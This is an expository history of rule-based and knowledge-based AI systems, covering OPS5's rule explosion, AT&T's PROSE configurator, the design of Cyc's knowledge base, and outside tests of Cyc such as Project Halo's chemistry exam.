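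OPS5 also made simple requirements long to write. A rule could join conditions on working memory with "and" but not with "or", so where either of two entries would do, the developer had to write two rules. Gerb gave the example of a requirement in five parts, each of which any of four kinds of entry could satisfy, which would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 rules. In practice, a one-line requirement in English often became a dozen rules or more. Developers copied and pasted these rules, so a single typing error could end up in scores of places. Some improvements took ten times longer than expected.

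Each of those 1,024 rules would be easy to read, but the requirement they have in common would not be written down in any of them.

The Institute rewrote the program in an extended version of Lisp, with the order of the steps written into the code. To group exposures, the new version goes through them in sequence. For each one, it looks for a reason to group it with the previous exposure, and if it finds one, it looks for a reason not to. A programmer can read this from top to bottom and add a line anywhere to print intermediate results. Gerb reported that the rewrite had greatly reduced the effort of maintaining and extending the program. The Institute was judging its own work, however, and some of the improvement must have come from no longer having OPS5's particular restrictions. A rule language that allowed "or" would have needed fewer rules, but its users would still have had to work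 out which rule came next.

OPS5 suited smaller jobs better. *Expert systems built by the Expert* describes an astronomer with no background in AI who wrote two sets of OPS5 rules, of 146 and 149 rules, without a knowledge engineer. The language's small vocabulary helped, as did being able to follow the program as it ran. But these rule sets differed from Transformation in more than size, since the astronomer following the rules had also written them.

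### AT&T's PROSE

PROSE, which AT&T used to configure telephone equipment, helps to separate the effect of rapid product changes on XCON's maintenance from the effect of its rules. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, but Wright and colleagues reported that PROSE's maintainers could keep up. In place of the kind of rules XCON used, PROSE had structured descriptions of the products, written in a language called C-Classic.

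One description covers a shelf that holds circuit packs, which are plug-in electronic boards. It lists the shelf's attributes and the values each can take. The shelf can serve between 0 and 224 lines of a standard type, for instance, and hold between 0 and 7 packs for them. C-Classic does have rules, and two of them apply to this shelf:

- The number of line packs is at most 7 minus the number of monitoring packs, because both kinds go into the same seven slots.
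- The number of line packs equals the number of lines divided by 28, minus the number of common packs, which supply power and connections.

Suppose a customer wants 224 lines, one common pack and two monitoring packs. The formula for lines requires 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 line packs, but the slots leave room for only 7 − 2 = 5. C-Classic detects the contradiction, and PROSE then explains it and leaves the user to decide what to give up. With 168 lines, the customer would need 168 ÷ 28 − 1 = 5 line packs, which fit.

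The result is the same whichever of these rules the program applies first. Each adds a restriction and leaves the other in force, so a new rule cannot silently override an old one, as Rule B overrode Rule A. If a new rule makes a legal order impossible, it produces a visible contradiction.

C-Classic also checks the descriptions against one another when it loads them. The developers had to investigate every inconsistency it reported, because each meant that somebody had misunderstood the product or written the description wrongly. Wright and colleagues compared this to programming in a language that rejects data of the wrong type before the program runs. Soon after the first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to the product that PROSE configured. The developers updated the knowledge base without changing the layers of software above it. The new information was available at once to the sales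 staff who priced orders, the engineers who specified them, and the clerks who checked lists that customers had written themselves.

Consistency checks cannot catch every mistake. If an author wrote 8 slots instead of 7, the formula would allow six line packs alongside two monitoring packs. Six is within the permitted range of 0 to 7, so the description would contain no contradiction, and the factory would receive an order for a shelf with one pack too many.

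Some control remained in PROSE as well. The rule about slots tests whether the program has a value yet for the number of monitoring packs, which is a fact about the program, not the shelf. Most of the control was in ordinary code outside the knowledge base. To price an order, this code tried to find a solution with one frame of equipment, then with two, and so on until it succeeded. For the first product, the knowledge base made up only 15 per cent of the software. The descriptions could be simple partly because they did not have to specify how to search.

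PROSE is only roughly comparable to XCON. Its developers described it as moderately sized, and it had a separate knowledge base for each product, while XCON's 6,200 rules shared one working memory. PROSE's own developers, including Weixelbaum, who wrote the C-Classic reference manual, reported its success, but they did not time changes or count the faults that followed.

The team found that product experts could easily understand the descriptions with a little help. An expert typically sat in on code inspections and often corrected misunderstandings. Developers still made the changes to the descriptions. Most of the experts were not programmers and had little or no experience with C-Classic, and in 1993 the team was still planning tools that would let the experts update the knowledge base themselves.

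## Cyc: how a knowledge base of millions of assertions is organised

Douglas Lenat began building Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and his company Cycorp later took it over. The name comes from "encyclopedia". Lenat wanted a single knowledge base that covered everyday life, whereas PROSE had a separate one for each product. Cyc's builders changed its basic design several times as it grew, usually because the old design could not express something or had become too slow.

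### Why Lenat wanted common sense

In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd named brittleness and the amount of labour as two obstacles to building large programs. They thought one very large store of general knowledge would reduce both.

They argue that expert systems are brittle because these systems have nothing to fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. People in that position use more general knowledge, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, or draw an analogy with a distant subject. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and look for ways to contain it. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a history of Cyc by its developers, repeats two of Lenat's examples. In one, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old whose application lists twenty years in the same job. In the other, a user describes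 a rusty 1969 Chevrolet to a program for skin diseases, which diagnoses measles.

A programmer could add a check for either mistake, but only after thinking of it. Lenat hoped that a few facts about ages, jobs and inanimate objects would catch these errors and thousands of others that nobody had foreseen. This works only where general knowledge is enough. It would catch the error in the loan application, but supplying the treatment missing from McCarthy's cholera case requires medical knowledge as well as common sense.

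The argument about labour is that new knowledge gets easier to add as the base grows. Builders of expert systems often made a new entry by copying a similar one and editing it. In a base of a couple of hundred entries, they seldom had a close match. In a very large base, someone adding Britannia metal could copy the entry for pewter and change the few details that differ.

Lenat expected that people would have to write the first million or so statements by hand, because a program could not collect this knowledge by reading or by machine learning, at least at first. To learn common sense from text, a program would already need some. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", for example, "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell the difference.

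### The forecasts and the counts

The 1985 plan used a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles. Lenat and colleagues would first encode about 400 of them, chosen to be as different as possible, along with the common sense a reader needs to understand them. A team of 10 to 50 people would then enter the other 99 per cent by copying and editing. Lenat and colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day. In autumn 1985 an average article still needed dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles.

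Panton and colleagues recalled a larger plan for a series of ten-year efforts that would each take two to ten person-centuries. The first would build the knowledge base, and the others would deal with natural language and automated discovery. The 150 person-years covered only entering articles.

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work by then. He counted concepts and assertions instead of articles, so his figures do not show whether copying and editing went as fast as he had hoped, or whether the need for new concepts fell. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) gives a more detailed count.

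| Date | Terms | Assertions | Effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, forecast for the first 400 articles | About 10,000 frames | Not given | Not given | Lenat and colleagues |
| 1985, forecast for the encyclopedia | Not given | Not given | About 150 person-years | Lenat and colleagues |
| 1995 | About 100,000 | About 1 million written by hand, and millions more inferred and stored | About 100 person-years | Lenat |
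| 2006 | Not given | Millions | Not given | Panton and colleagues |
| 2016, only what the engine uses by default when chaining backward | 365,593 concepts | About 1.11 million | Not given | Sharma and colleagues |

Widely repeated figures for 2017 are higher still, at about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million assertions, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. That much work would be more than six times the 1985 estimate, though for a larger task.

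Of the 1.11 million assertions in the 2016 total, 986,965 state only that one kind of thing is a kind of another, as dogs are a kind of mammal. About 124,000 are rules connecting one relation with another. Most of this part of Cyc is therefore classification, and its entries are very easy to read individually.

Lenat called the exact counts of assertions "a red herring", because the same knowledge can be written as many assertions or as few. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. Its builders related them with one general assertion: given two professions, either one is a specialisation of the other or people are likely to practise them independently. They added a thousand short statements such as "surgeons are doctors". The alternative was to write a million statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". The general assertion saves a great deal of work, but a reader who looks up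 doctors will find nothing about plumbers and has to know that the general assertion exists.

### Frames with Lisp inside them

In the first version of Cyc, each concept had a frame, a record with named slots for its properties. The first article the team encoded was about coke. The frame for coke recorded that it is a grey solid fuel, that a process called coking leaves it behind, and that smelting uses it up.

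A seemingly simple sentence could need several slots. The team found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be short in absolute terms, or short compared with the wings of other water birds. In the article, the statement meant that grebes' wings are small for their bodies, compared with those of other water birds. Each meaning got its own slot, with Lisp code that defined how to calculate it. The code for one slot divided the actual size by the expected size. To know exactly what "small" meant in a frame, a person had to look up the slot and read its code.

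The team also moved information to the most general frame for which it was true. The frame for irrigation began with a long description of how irrigation works. Nearly all of it applied to transport of any kind, so the team moved it up through the frames for conducting water and conducting fluids to the one for transporting. The irrigation frame then listed only the pipes and ditches that carry the water and the forces that move it. This removed duplicates, which had made MYCIN's and XCON's rules harder to maintain, but a reader had to follow several links upward to find out what irrigation involves.

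Lenat and colleagues gave a worked example of what these links could do. A medical expert enters a rule: if a doctor asks a patient in an interview whether he has some symptom, and he answers yes, then he has it. The rule needs exceptions, and builders of expert systems usually discovered them through mistakes. In Cyc the expert first has to connect each term in the rule to the rest of the knowledge base, so he records that `AskedInInterview` is a kind of `Querying`. The program then looks for the ways in which such an interview can fail:

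1. The frame for `AskedInInterview` has no slot for ways of failing. The program turns to the frame that describes this slot, where a Lisp function tells it to collect the failures of every smaller action involved.
2. It finds these actions by following the links upward from `Querying` to frames such as `Communicating` and `Remembering`.
3. None of those frames lists any failures either. Another Lisp function tells the program to take whatever conditions an action requires and negate them.
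4. Communicating requires that the listener can understand and that the speaker wants to communicate. Remembering requires an accurate memory.

The result is six possible exceptions, none of which had been written for this rule. For example, the patient may not have understood the question, the patient may not have wanted to tell the truth, or the doctor may have misremembered the answer. The example illustrates well what Lenat meant by connecting an expert's terms to general knowledge, but the authors chose it, so it does not show how often the method would find useful exceptions.

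A reader could see little of the program's behaviour in one frame. `AskedInInterview` contained a single line, and the exceptions came from half a dozen other frames and from code attached to two slots. Lenat and colleagues warned that requesting one value could set off minutes of processing.

### From frames to logic

Frames suited statements that connect two things, such as coke and its colour, but Lenat listed several kinds that they handled badly. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" connects three things. "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" describes a want within a belief. "Every married person married someone" is about everybody in a group, without naming anyone. Cyc's developers also wanted to make statements about other statements, such as who had entered a rule and when.

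They therefore replaced frames with CycL, a language based on first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic for statements containing "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Panton and colleagues printed this assertion and the English that Cyc generates from it:

| CycL | Cyc's English |
|---|---|
| `(#$hasDiet #$Termite #$Wood)` | Termites typically eat wood. |

The relation comes first, followed by the things it relates. The `#$` marks a name as a Cyc term. As in MYCIN, the program produces the English from a sentence pattern. The pattern for `hasDiet` supplies the word "typically", which does not appear in the assertion itself.

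Most assertions in Cyc hold only by default, so the program accepts them until it finds an exception. CycL has five truth values: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default, and false without exception. When there are arguments both for and against a statement, the engine compares them. One of its policies is to prefer a rule without exceptions to a default rule, other things being equal.

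Cyc's builders at first gave every assertion a number for its certainty, much as MYCIN's builders did. Lenat described how people would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly stronger than another. Because any two numbers can be compared, each new number affected the ranking of rules its author had never seen. He thought this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's builders dropped the numbers except where they had real statistics, and wrote explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another. A later reader can look up, question or delete such a statement, but can't tell why one rule was given 0.99982 and another 0.99981.

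The change to logic also helped readers. An assertion no longer depended on a Lisp function to define it, and "all" or "not" meant the same thing everywhere. To justify an answer, Cyc could list the facts, rules and methods of inference behind it. When asked whether the Earth can run a marathon, it answered no and gave a proof that inanimate objects cannot run marathons.

But CycL is not easy for someone without training. "Bill Clinton sleeps" becomes

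`(#$thereExists ?SLEEPS (#$and (#$isa ?SLEEPS #$Sleeping) (#$bodilyDoer ?SLEEPS #$BillClinton)))`

In English, this means that there is an event, it is a case of sleeping, and Bill Clinton is the one sleeping. Panton and colleagues acknowledged that their engineers had to become skilled at translating between English and CycL, and that entering knowledge this way was tedious. Cyc can also generate English in two styles, one short but possibly ambiguous, the other precise but possibly wordy and stilted.

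### Microtheories

Panton and colleagues gave up trying to keep Cyc's whole knowledge base consistent. They explained why with the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires do not exist. Both statements are right, the first about stories and the second about the real world. A knowledge base of millions of assertions contains far too many such clashes to remove.

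Cyc's developers first tried to write assertions that would hold in any setting, and put them all into one large pool. They later divided the pool into microtheories, which are sets of assertions that share certain assumptions, such as that the people involved are healthy and awake, or that the events happen in vampire stories. The assertions in a microtheory must be consistent with one another, but they may contradict assertions in other microtheories. Lenat compared the arrangement to a suit of armour made of small rigid plates joined at a few places. In 1995 Cyc had dozens of general microtheories and hundreds of specialised ones, on subjects such as weddings, camping trips and driving a car.

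One microtheory, `NormalPhysicalConditionsMt`, contains the assertion that fluorine is a gas. It also contains the assumption that temperature and pressure are in the normal range for the Earth's surface, which applies to the whole microtheory and so doesn't have to be repeated for each substance. Another microtheory could describe a laboratory that keeps fluorine cold enough to be liquid, and the two would not conflict as long as they stayed separate. If the program imports an assertion from the first into the second, it must include any assumption that the second doesn't share. The imported statement becomes "if temperature and pressure are normal, fluorine is a gas", which is true in the laboratory but doesn't imply that the fluorine there is a gas.

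Microtheories also save time, because the engine can ignore those irrelevant to the question. They limit the damage a new assertion can do, so a maintainer who adds a fact about vampires doesn't need to check it against the medical assertions.

Microtheories make a single assertion harder to read correctly, however. "Fluorine is a gas" no longer includes the conditions under which it is true, so the reader has to find out which microtheory it belongs to and what that microtheory assumes. The same question can also get different answers in different microtheories. Authors have to put each assertion in the right place, too. If an author mistakenly filed the laboratory's "fluorine is a liquid" under normal conditions, any answer that relied on those conditions could be wrong, although the sentence itself would look no different. Davis and King would have recognised the difficulty from rules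 whose meaning depended on their position in a list, but in Cyc the context at least has a name, and authors can write assertions about it.

### One form for people, others for the engine

A more expressive language is also harder to reason with. In the frame version, Lenat's team had limited what authors could write partly to keep the program fast. They eventually divided Cyc into two levels so that one language didn't have to be both expressive and fast. People write CycL at what Lenat called the epistemological level, which contains the system's knowledge. The program reasons about that knowledge efficiently at the heuristic level, using its own specialised representations and algorithms, along with tests for when each applies.

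The relation `genls`, which links a kind of thing to a broader kind, shows why this was necessary. If surgeons are doctors and doctors are people, then surgeons are people. A single CycL rule can express this principle. But Sharma and colleagues noted that a request for every kind of person has more than 6,700 answers, and an engine that applied the rule one step at a time would repeat many steps. Cyc has a module that stores the results of following these chains so that it can look them up.

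Other modules handle narrower jobs, such as balancing chemical equations. According to widely repeated figures, there were 20 such modules in 1994 and more than 1,050 in 2017. If those figures and the ones for assertions are right, the number of modules grew about 50-fold while the number of assertions grew about 25-fold.

Panton and colleagues described how Cyc reads some facts, such as share prices, directly from outside databases rather than storing them in its knowledge base. For these databases, the knowledge base contains only CycL descriptions of what each column means, for example that it contains people's office telephone numbers. A maintainer can read those descriptions, but Cyc's answers may change even when nobody has edited an assertion.

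Lenat's team also accepted that the engine would sometimes miss answers that follow from the assertions. In his words, they "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency". This matters more for predicting what Cyc will do than any other change described here. A reader might see that a conclusion follows from three clear assertions and still not know whether Cyc would draw it.

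Because most assertions are defaults, a missed step could in principle also produce a wrong answer. If one default supports a conclusion, but a long chain of reasoning leads to an exception, the engine may find the default and stop before it reaches the exception. It will then accept the conclusion, and its justification will be accurate but incomplete, with no sign that the search ended too soon.

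### How Cyc chooses what to try next

When Cyc chains backward, the search can be very large because many rules may apply to each question. Cycorp's glossary describes a component called the Tactician, which keeps a list of tasks the engine could do next, chooses one, and passes it to another component to carry out. The company reserves further details for its employees. Outsiders with access to the knowledge base can therefore read the assertions, but not the full method for deciding which to use first.

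This choice resembles conflict resolution in XCON, where the order of the rules could change the result. The order in which Cyc's engine applies assertions does not affect what logically follows from them, but it matters greatly in practice because the engine has limited time, and a poor choice may lead it to give up on a question it could have answered.

Cycorp's engineers originally wrote these search heuristics by hand. In *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues (2007) tried learning them through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to how well they turn out. They used ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc released to researchers, and trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Some of the test questions needed tens of thousands of inference steps. They found that the program answered test questions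 faster after training, and that the learned method did better than the existing one, which people had put considerable effort into tuning.

Three of the four researchers worked at Cycorp, so this was not an independent test of Cyc. But they compared the new method with Cycorp's earlier work, and had no obvious reason to make that work look bad. They also expected the problem to grow, since simple inference systems slow down as they gain more facts.

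Sharma and colleagues later used decision trees and regression for the same purpose. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests, and regression fits a formula to past data. As far as they knew, nobody in AI had used these methods to control inference in a large common-sense system.

Learned search leaves Cyc's proofs as readable as before. When the engine finds an answer, it can still list the assertions it used, and a person can check each step. But learned search makes it harder to explain why the engine found that answer and missed another. An engineer who wrote a heuristic can at least give a reason for it, while a learned heuristic depends on which questions the researchers used for training, and Cyc's assertions contain no information about those questions.

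### Does the name of a term mean anything to the program?

Before Lenat started Cyc, Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott behind XCON) warned AI researchers about the names they gave to parts of their programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he argued that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may convince himself and his readers that it understands something. He suggested giving it a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anybody is still convinced.

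Lenat and colleagues made the same criticism of expert systems, calling it the "knowledge illusion". The rule about asking a patient for symptoms makes sense to people because they already know about patients and interviews. They wrote that, to the program, the rule might as well state that if the result of `F083(A,B,C)` was `D`, then `F002(B,C)` is true.

Applying the same test to the termite assertion, by giving its terms meaningless names, turns it into `(R1 C1 C2)`. If Cyc contained nothing else about these three terms, it could answer only questions about which things stand in the relation R1. It could still print "Termites typically eat wood", because the sentence pattern and the words are attached to the terms, whatever their names. The English sentence is therefore no better evidence of knowledge than the name `Termite`.

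The team replied that entries in Cyc are "nothing more than their set of interconnections". Suppose Cyc also has assertions that many houses contain wood, and that an animal that eats a material damages things made of it. It can then conclude that termites damage houses. Replacing every name with a number would not change this conclusion. The six exceptions in the medical interview example also came from the links between `AskedInInterview` and other frames, so they would have been the same under any name.

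This answers the objection that the terms are empty, but it makes their content a matter of degree. Two or three assertions about C1 and C2 would fit clothes moths and wool as well as termites and wood, and adding more assertions rules out more of these other readings. Lenat and colleagues conceded that no medical expert system had the dozens of things an average five-year-old knows about having a symptom or a disease, so they denied that the systems understood even the word "has". Cyc was meant to supply such knowledge, but the name `Termite` doesn't show how much of it Cyc's builders have entered. A reader will probably assume that Cyc contains the fact that termites are small and live in colonies, but can check only by reading the surrounding assertions or asking a test question.

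Names can also mislead the people who add assertions. With tens of thousands of relations available, an author is likely to search for one by name. To guard against misuse, Lenat and colleagues wrote restrictions into the knowledge base on how each slot could be used, so that the program could point out violations. They expected to need hundreds of these restrictions and eventually thousands. A restriction that limited `hasDiet` to living things would stop an author from using it for cars and petrol, but not from using it for what zookeepers feed an animal when other authors had used it for what the animal eats in the wild.

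## Cyc: what outsiders found when they tested and reused it

Test questions are one way to find out how much knowledge is attached to a name like `Termite`, but few people outside the project ever got to ask Cyc any. According to Stanford Magazine, Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts who did. He questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994, ten years after the project began, and thought that both its reasoning and its knowledge fell short of what had been claimed for it.

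Pratt had prepared a list of questions, but the session hardly got into them, according to *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list post by someone who had read his report. The writer thought Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect. The post puts Cyc at 1.4 million assertions, three times as many as when Pratt saw it in 1994, which implies about 470,000 then. Lenat reported about a million in 1995. The 1994 and 1995 figures may not count the same things, because Cyc's staff had removed redundancies shortly before Pratt's visit, cutting the base to a quarter of its size.

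One short session can't establish what a system of that size contains. Pratt's disappointment is better evidence of how well the project's own reports described the system, and those reports were the only information most outsiders had.

### Reusing Cyc's terms

Lenat had predicted that new knowledge would get easier to add as the base grew. Engineers could test this in the High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 1996 to 2000. DARPA wanted to show that teams could quickly build systems of more than 100,000 axioms (logical statements like Cyc's assertions) and use them to answer questions. Companies that worked with Cycorp on DARPA contracts could use a large part of Cyc that the public never saw.

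In 1999 Paul Cohen and colleagues reported on the programme's first year in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* They measured reuse by the share of a new axiom's terms that were already in the knowledge base. An axiom with four terms, three of them already there, would score 75 per cent. They found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much of it the engineers used.

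This measure shows whether engineers found existing terms they could use, but not whether the assertions attached to those terms were useful. An engineer might reuse the term for a river without needing anything else Cyc contains about rivers. Project Halo provided better evidence on this point because it compared Cyc's performance with that of much smaller knowledge bases.

### A chemistry exam for three programs

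Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could tutor students and assist researchers in many sciences. To find out what existing technology could do, Vulcan paid three teams to encode the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, and then gave their programs an exam. The teams came from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and SRI International, a California research institute that worked with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

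The pages covered the quantities of substances in reactions, reactions in solution, and chemical equilibrium. These topics require long chains of reasoning but no diagrams or uncertain evidence. Each team had four months and 50 sample questions. Vulcan then locked the finished programs on its own servers and released 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement exams that American school students take to earn university credit. Half were multiple-choice, and the rest required calculations or written answers, often in several parts.

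The programs could not read English, so each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language. A committee checked that the translations had not left anything out or added anything. Three chemistry professors independently graded the printed answers. They marked each of 168 parts out of one for correctness and out of one for the written justification.

Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004) published the average scores in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*. The fourth column of the table shows each team's justification score divided by its correctness score.

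| Team | Correctness | Justification | Justification ÷ correctness | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 73% | About 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 73% | About 2 hours |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | 65% | Over 12 hours |

Barker and colleagues belonged to the SRI team, but Vulcan hired the graders. Barker's group calculated that 49 per cent corresponds to a grade of 3 on the exam's five-point scale, enough for credit at many good universities. The average student grade was 2.82. The group called the comparison approximate because Halo covered only part of the syllabus and the graders took no marks off for wrong answers. *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, by the team's members in the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group, adds that the three graders differed in strictness but ranked the programs in the same order.

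Cycorp lost many of its marks on the multiple-choice questions, where it scored just over 50 per cent and the other two teams scored about 70. Its program first tried to prove one of the five options. If that failed, it tried to rule options out by disproving them. Sometimes several options remained, so it gave more than one letter and got no credit. The other teams had decided in advance which approach to use for each question. On the detailed questions, which mostly required calculation, Cycorp did slightly better than both other teams.

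### Why Cyc's justifications lost marks

Cyc produced a justification for every question it answered correctly. The graders rarely found mistakes in these justifications, but they objected to the length. Some ran to more than 16 pages, while one grader thought no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning. A typical comment was that the calculations were "correct but once again buried". *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a set of slides about Halo, sums up Cyc's problem as "issues with answer justification and question focus".

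Cyc's explanations were far too long because it used sentence patterns that could describe any step of a proof, even if nobody had written a description of that step. If an answer involved an equation, Cyc could print every piece of arithmetic, which made the one principle of chemistry that mattered hard to find. Cycorp's engineers spent much of their effort on filters to remove trivial steps, but the filters let too many through. The generated English was also clumsy.

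The other teams wrote the text of their explanations by hand. Ontoprise's engine logged the rules it applied, and a second run turned the log into English. One question gave an acid's concentration, 0.2 molar, and its pH, 3, and asked for the constant that measures how readily the acid splits into ions. The log recorded the rule used and the two values. An explanation rule written for that rule supplied the formula and the working: 0.001 × 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.000005. Ontoprise wrote 138 explanation rules in addition to the 345 axioms that produced the answers.

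The SRI team attached templates to its rules. The template for calculating the concentration of ions in a solution had an opening sentence, a list of facts to explain, and a closing sentence with a blank for the result. For sodium hydroxide, the program began with the principle that a strong electrolyte, a substance that splits up completely in water, gives the maximum concentration of ions. It then explained that sodium hydroxide is a strong base and therefore a strong electrolyte, and finished by giving the concentration as 1.00 molar. All three graders thought SRI's justifications were the best.

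The scores exaggerate how much Cyc's style lowered its marks. The graders seldom gave a mark for justifying a wrong answer, so a program with fewer correct answers would have scored lower on justification even if its explanations were well written. If Cycorp had earned justification marks at the other two teams' rate, which was 73 per cent of the correctness score, it would have received about 27 per cent instead of 24. By this rough calculation, poor explanations account for 3 of the 12 points between Cycorp and SRI, and Cycorp's fewer correct answers account for the other 9.

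The format of the test probably made matters worse. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group pointed out that the graders could not ask a program for more detail about one step, so the level of detail in each answer had to be set in advance. A physician using MYCIN saw one rule at a time and could type HOW to see more. Cyc might have done better if the graders had been able to ask for more detail about its proofs in the same way.

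### What the hand-written explanations gave up

Barker and colleagues had concluded from earlier expert systems that ordinary users cannot follow a full trace. Their templates solved this problem but had a drawback, which the researchers acknowledged. Engineers had to write many rules twice, once in the formal language and once in English, and nothing in the system checked that the two versions matched. A template could even support a conclusion with facts that the engine had not used to derive it.

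If an engineer corrects a rule but forgets to update its template, the program will use the new rule to reach its answer and describe the old one in its explanation, in clear English. This could not happen in MYCIN or Cyc, which generate their English from the stored entries. So the chemists gave their highest marks to explanations with a weaker guarantee of accuracy. They saw only the printed text and could not have compared it with what the engine had done.

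### A much larger knowledge base brought no measurable advantage

Cycorp's entry, OpenHalo, contained the 6,000 concepts of OpenCyc (a free version of Cyc), another 8,000 from the full Cyc, and 1,000 new ones. So about 93 per cent of its concepts already existed, though many of those from the full Cyc served only to generate English. Ontoprise started from scratch, and Barker and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of SRI's chemistry knowledge base was reused.

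OpenHalo's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but Cycorp could not show that the extra knowledge had improved its answers. Vulcan had included 25 free-form questions that went slightly beyond the syllabus, partly to see whether general knowledge would help. SRI did much better than Cycorp on these too. The size of the knowledge base slowed OpenHalo down. Its server crashed during the exam because of a memory fault, and the program then ran until the time limit, so it may have lost some answers. When all three teams later ran improved versions, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes, SRI's about half an hour, and Cycorp's about 27 hours.

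Four months was not long to adapt a system as big as Cyc, and the teams also differed in who wrote the chemistry. SRI employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws before the engineers encoded it. Cycorp's and Ontoprise's engineers worked from the textbook themselves, and both companies later said they would use chemists if they did it again. Halo's results don't separate the effect of Cyc's general knowledge from the effect of having no chemist, but they are evidence against the idea that general knowledge makes an expert unnecessary.

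All three programs failed a question that involved something close to the kind of mistake Lenat hoped common sense would catch. They had to give the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and say whether the answer was acceptable. The usual formula gives the concentration of hydrogen ions as √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵), or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is a pH of 7.4. But a pH above 7 means that a solution is alkaline, and dissolving an acid in water can't make it alkaline. The formula goes wrong because it ignores the hydrogen ions that the water supplies. To answer, a program had to detect that its own result was impossible.

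Another question was how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of the formula. All three knowledge bases contained enough information to work out the answer, but none of the engines had a method for making such a comparison. A reader of the relevant entries could reasonably have expected a correct answer.

SRI's engineers also introduced errors that a chemist would have spotted, such as a statement that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons). They had also assumed that any question about ionic equations concerned substances in solution, but one exam question was about a substance heated to 300°C. The engineers could read their entries but didn't know enough chemistry to see that some were false.

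Encoding the textbook cost each team roughly $10,000 a page. Barker and colleagues concluded that experts should encode the knowledge themselves, with better tools. *Project Halo Update* describes Vulcan's next system, AURA, which lets specialists in physics, chemistry and biology enter their own knowledge.

### Finding the right place in ResearchCyc

In 2010 Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran published a study of the usability of ResearchCyc, the version of Cyc that Cycorp licensed to researchers. Part of the study covered microtheories, which are sets of assertions that share assumptions. By then Cyc had more than 20,000 of them, arranged in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep.

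The hierarchy was hard to read because every microtheory had a direct link to the one at the top, `BaseKB`, whatever other links it had. `ClothingGMt`, for example, contained general information about clothing. It belonged under a microtheory about artefacts, which belonged under another containing the vocabulary for artefacts, which belonged under `BaseKB`. The direct link from `ClothingGMt` to `BaseKB` added no information, since the longer route already implied it. With thousands of these links, a reader had to reconstruct the real hierarchy by hand, which Conesa and colleagues found difficult and prone to error.

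They also wrote that a trained ontologist who knew Cyc well could easily take several minutes to choose the best microtheory for a new piece of knowledge. At five minutes each, placing 10,000 assertions would take more than 800 hours, which offsets some of the work that microtheories save.

### Liu's obituary for the project

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history assembled from interviews, talks, papers and archived web pages, concludes that the project failed. By this account, Cyc had reached about 30 million assertions after $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work, but the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Lenat had expected that once Cyc contained enough hand-written knowledge, it would start learning by reading and then carry out its own experiments. He forecast this turning point for about 1995. In 2001 he expected internet volunteers to help bring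 the total to 100 million assertions by 2007.

Liu estimated that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The drop might mean that Lenat was right about knowledge becoming easier to add. But later assertions might also have been easier to write because they came from the existing rules of particular businesses, or Cycorp's staff might have got faster with practice. Dividing the total cost by the total number of assertions gives nearly $7 each, more than either estimate, so the figures must be rough.

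Liu also found that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods for expert systems and for combining data, with no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over its competitors. Cycorp took the Halo exam and Vulcan published the results, so the claim that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks is too strong. But Cycorp came last in that exam, so the result does little to defend Cyc.

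Some former insiders had reached similar conclusions. One intern spent two summers at Cycorp, one writing facts such as "a cat has four legs" in logic and the other programming. After seeing how Cyc handled real problems, the intern decided that formal logic was a poor model of human thought.

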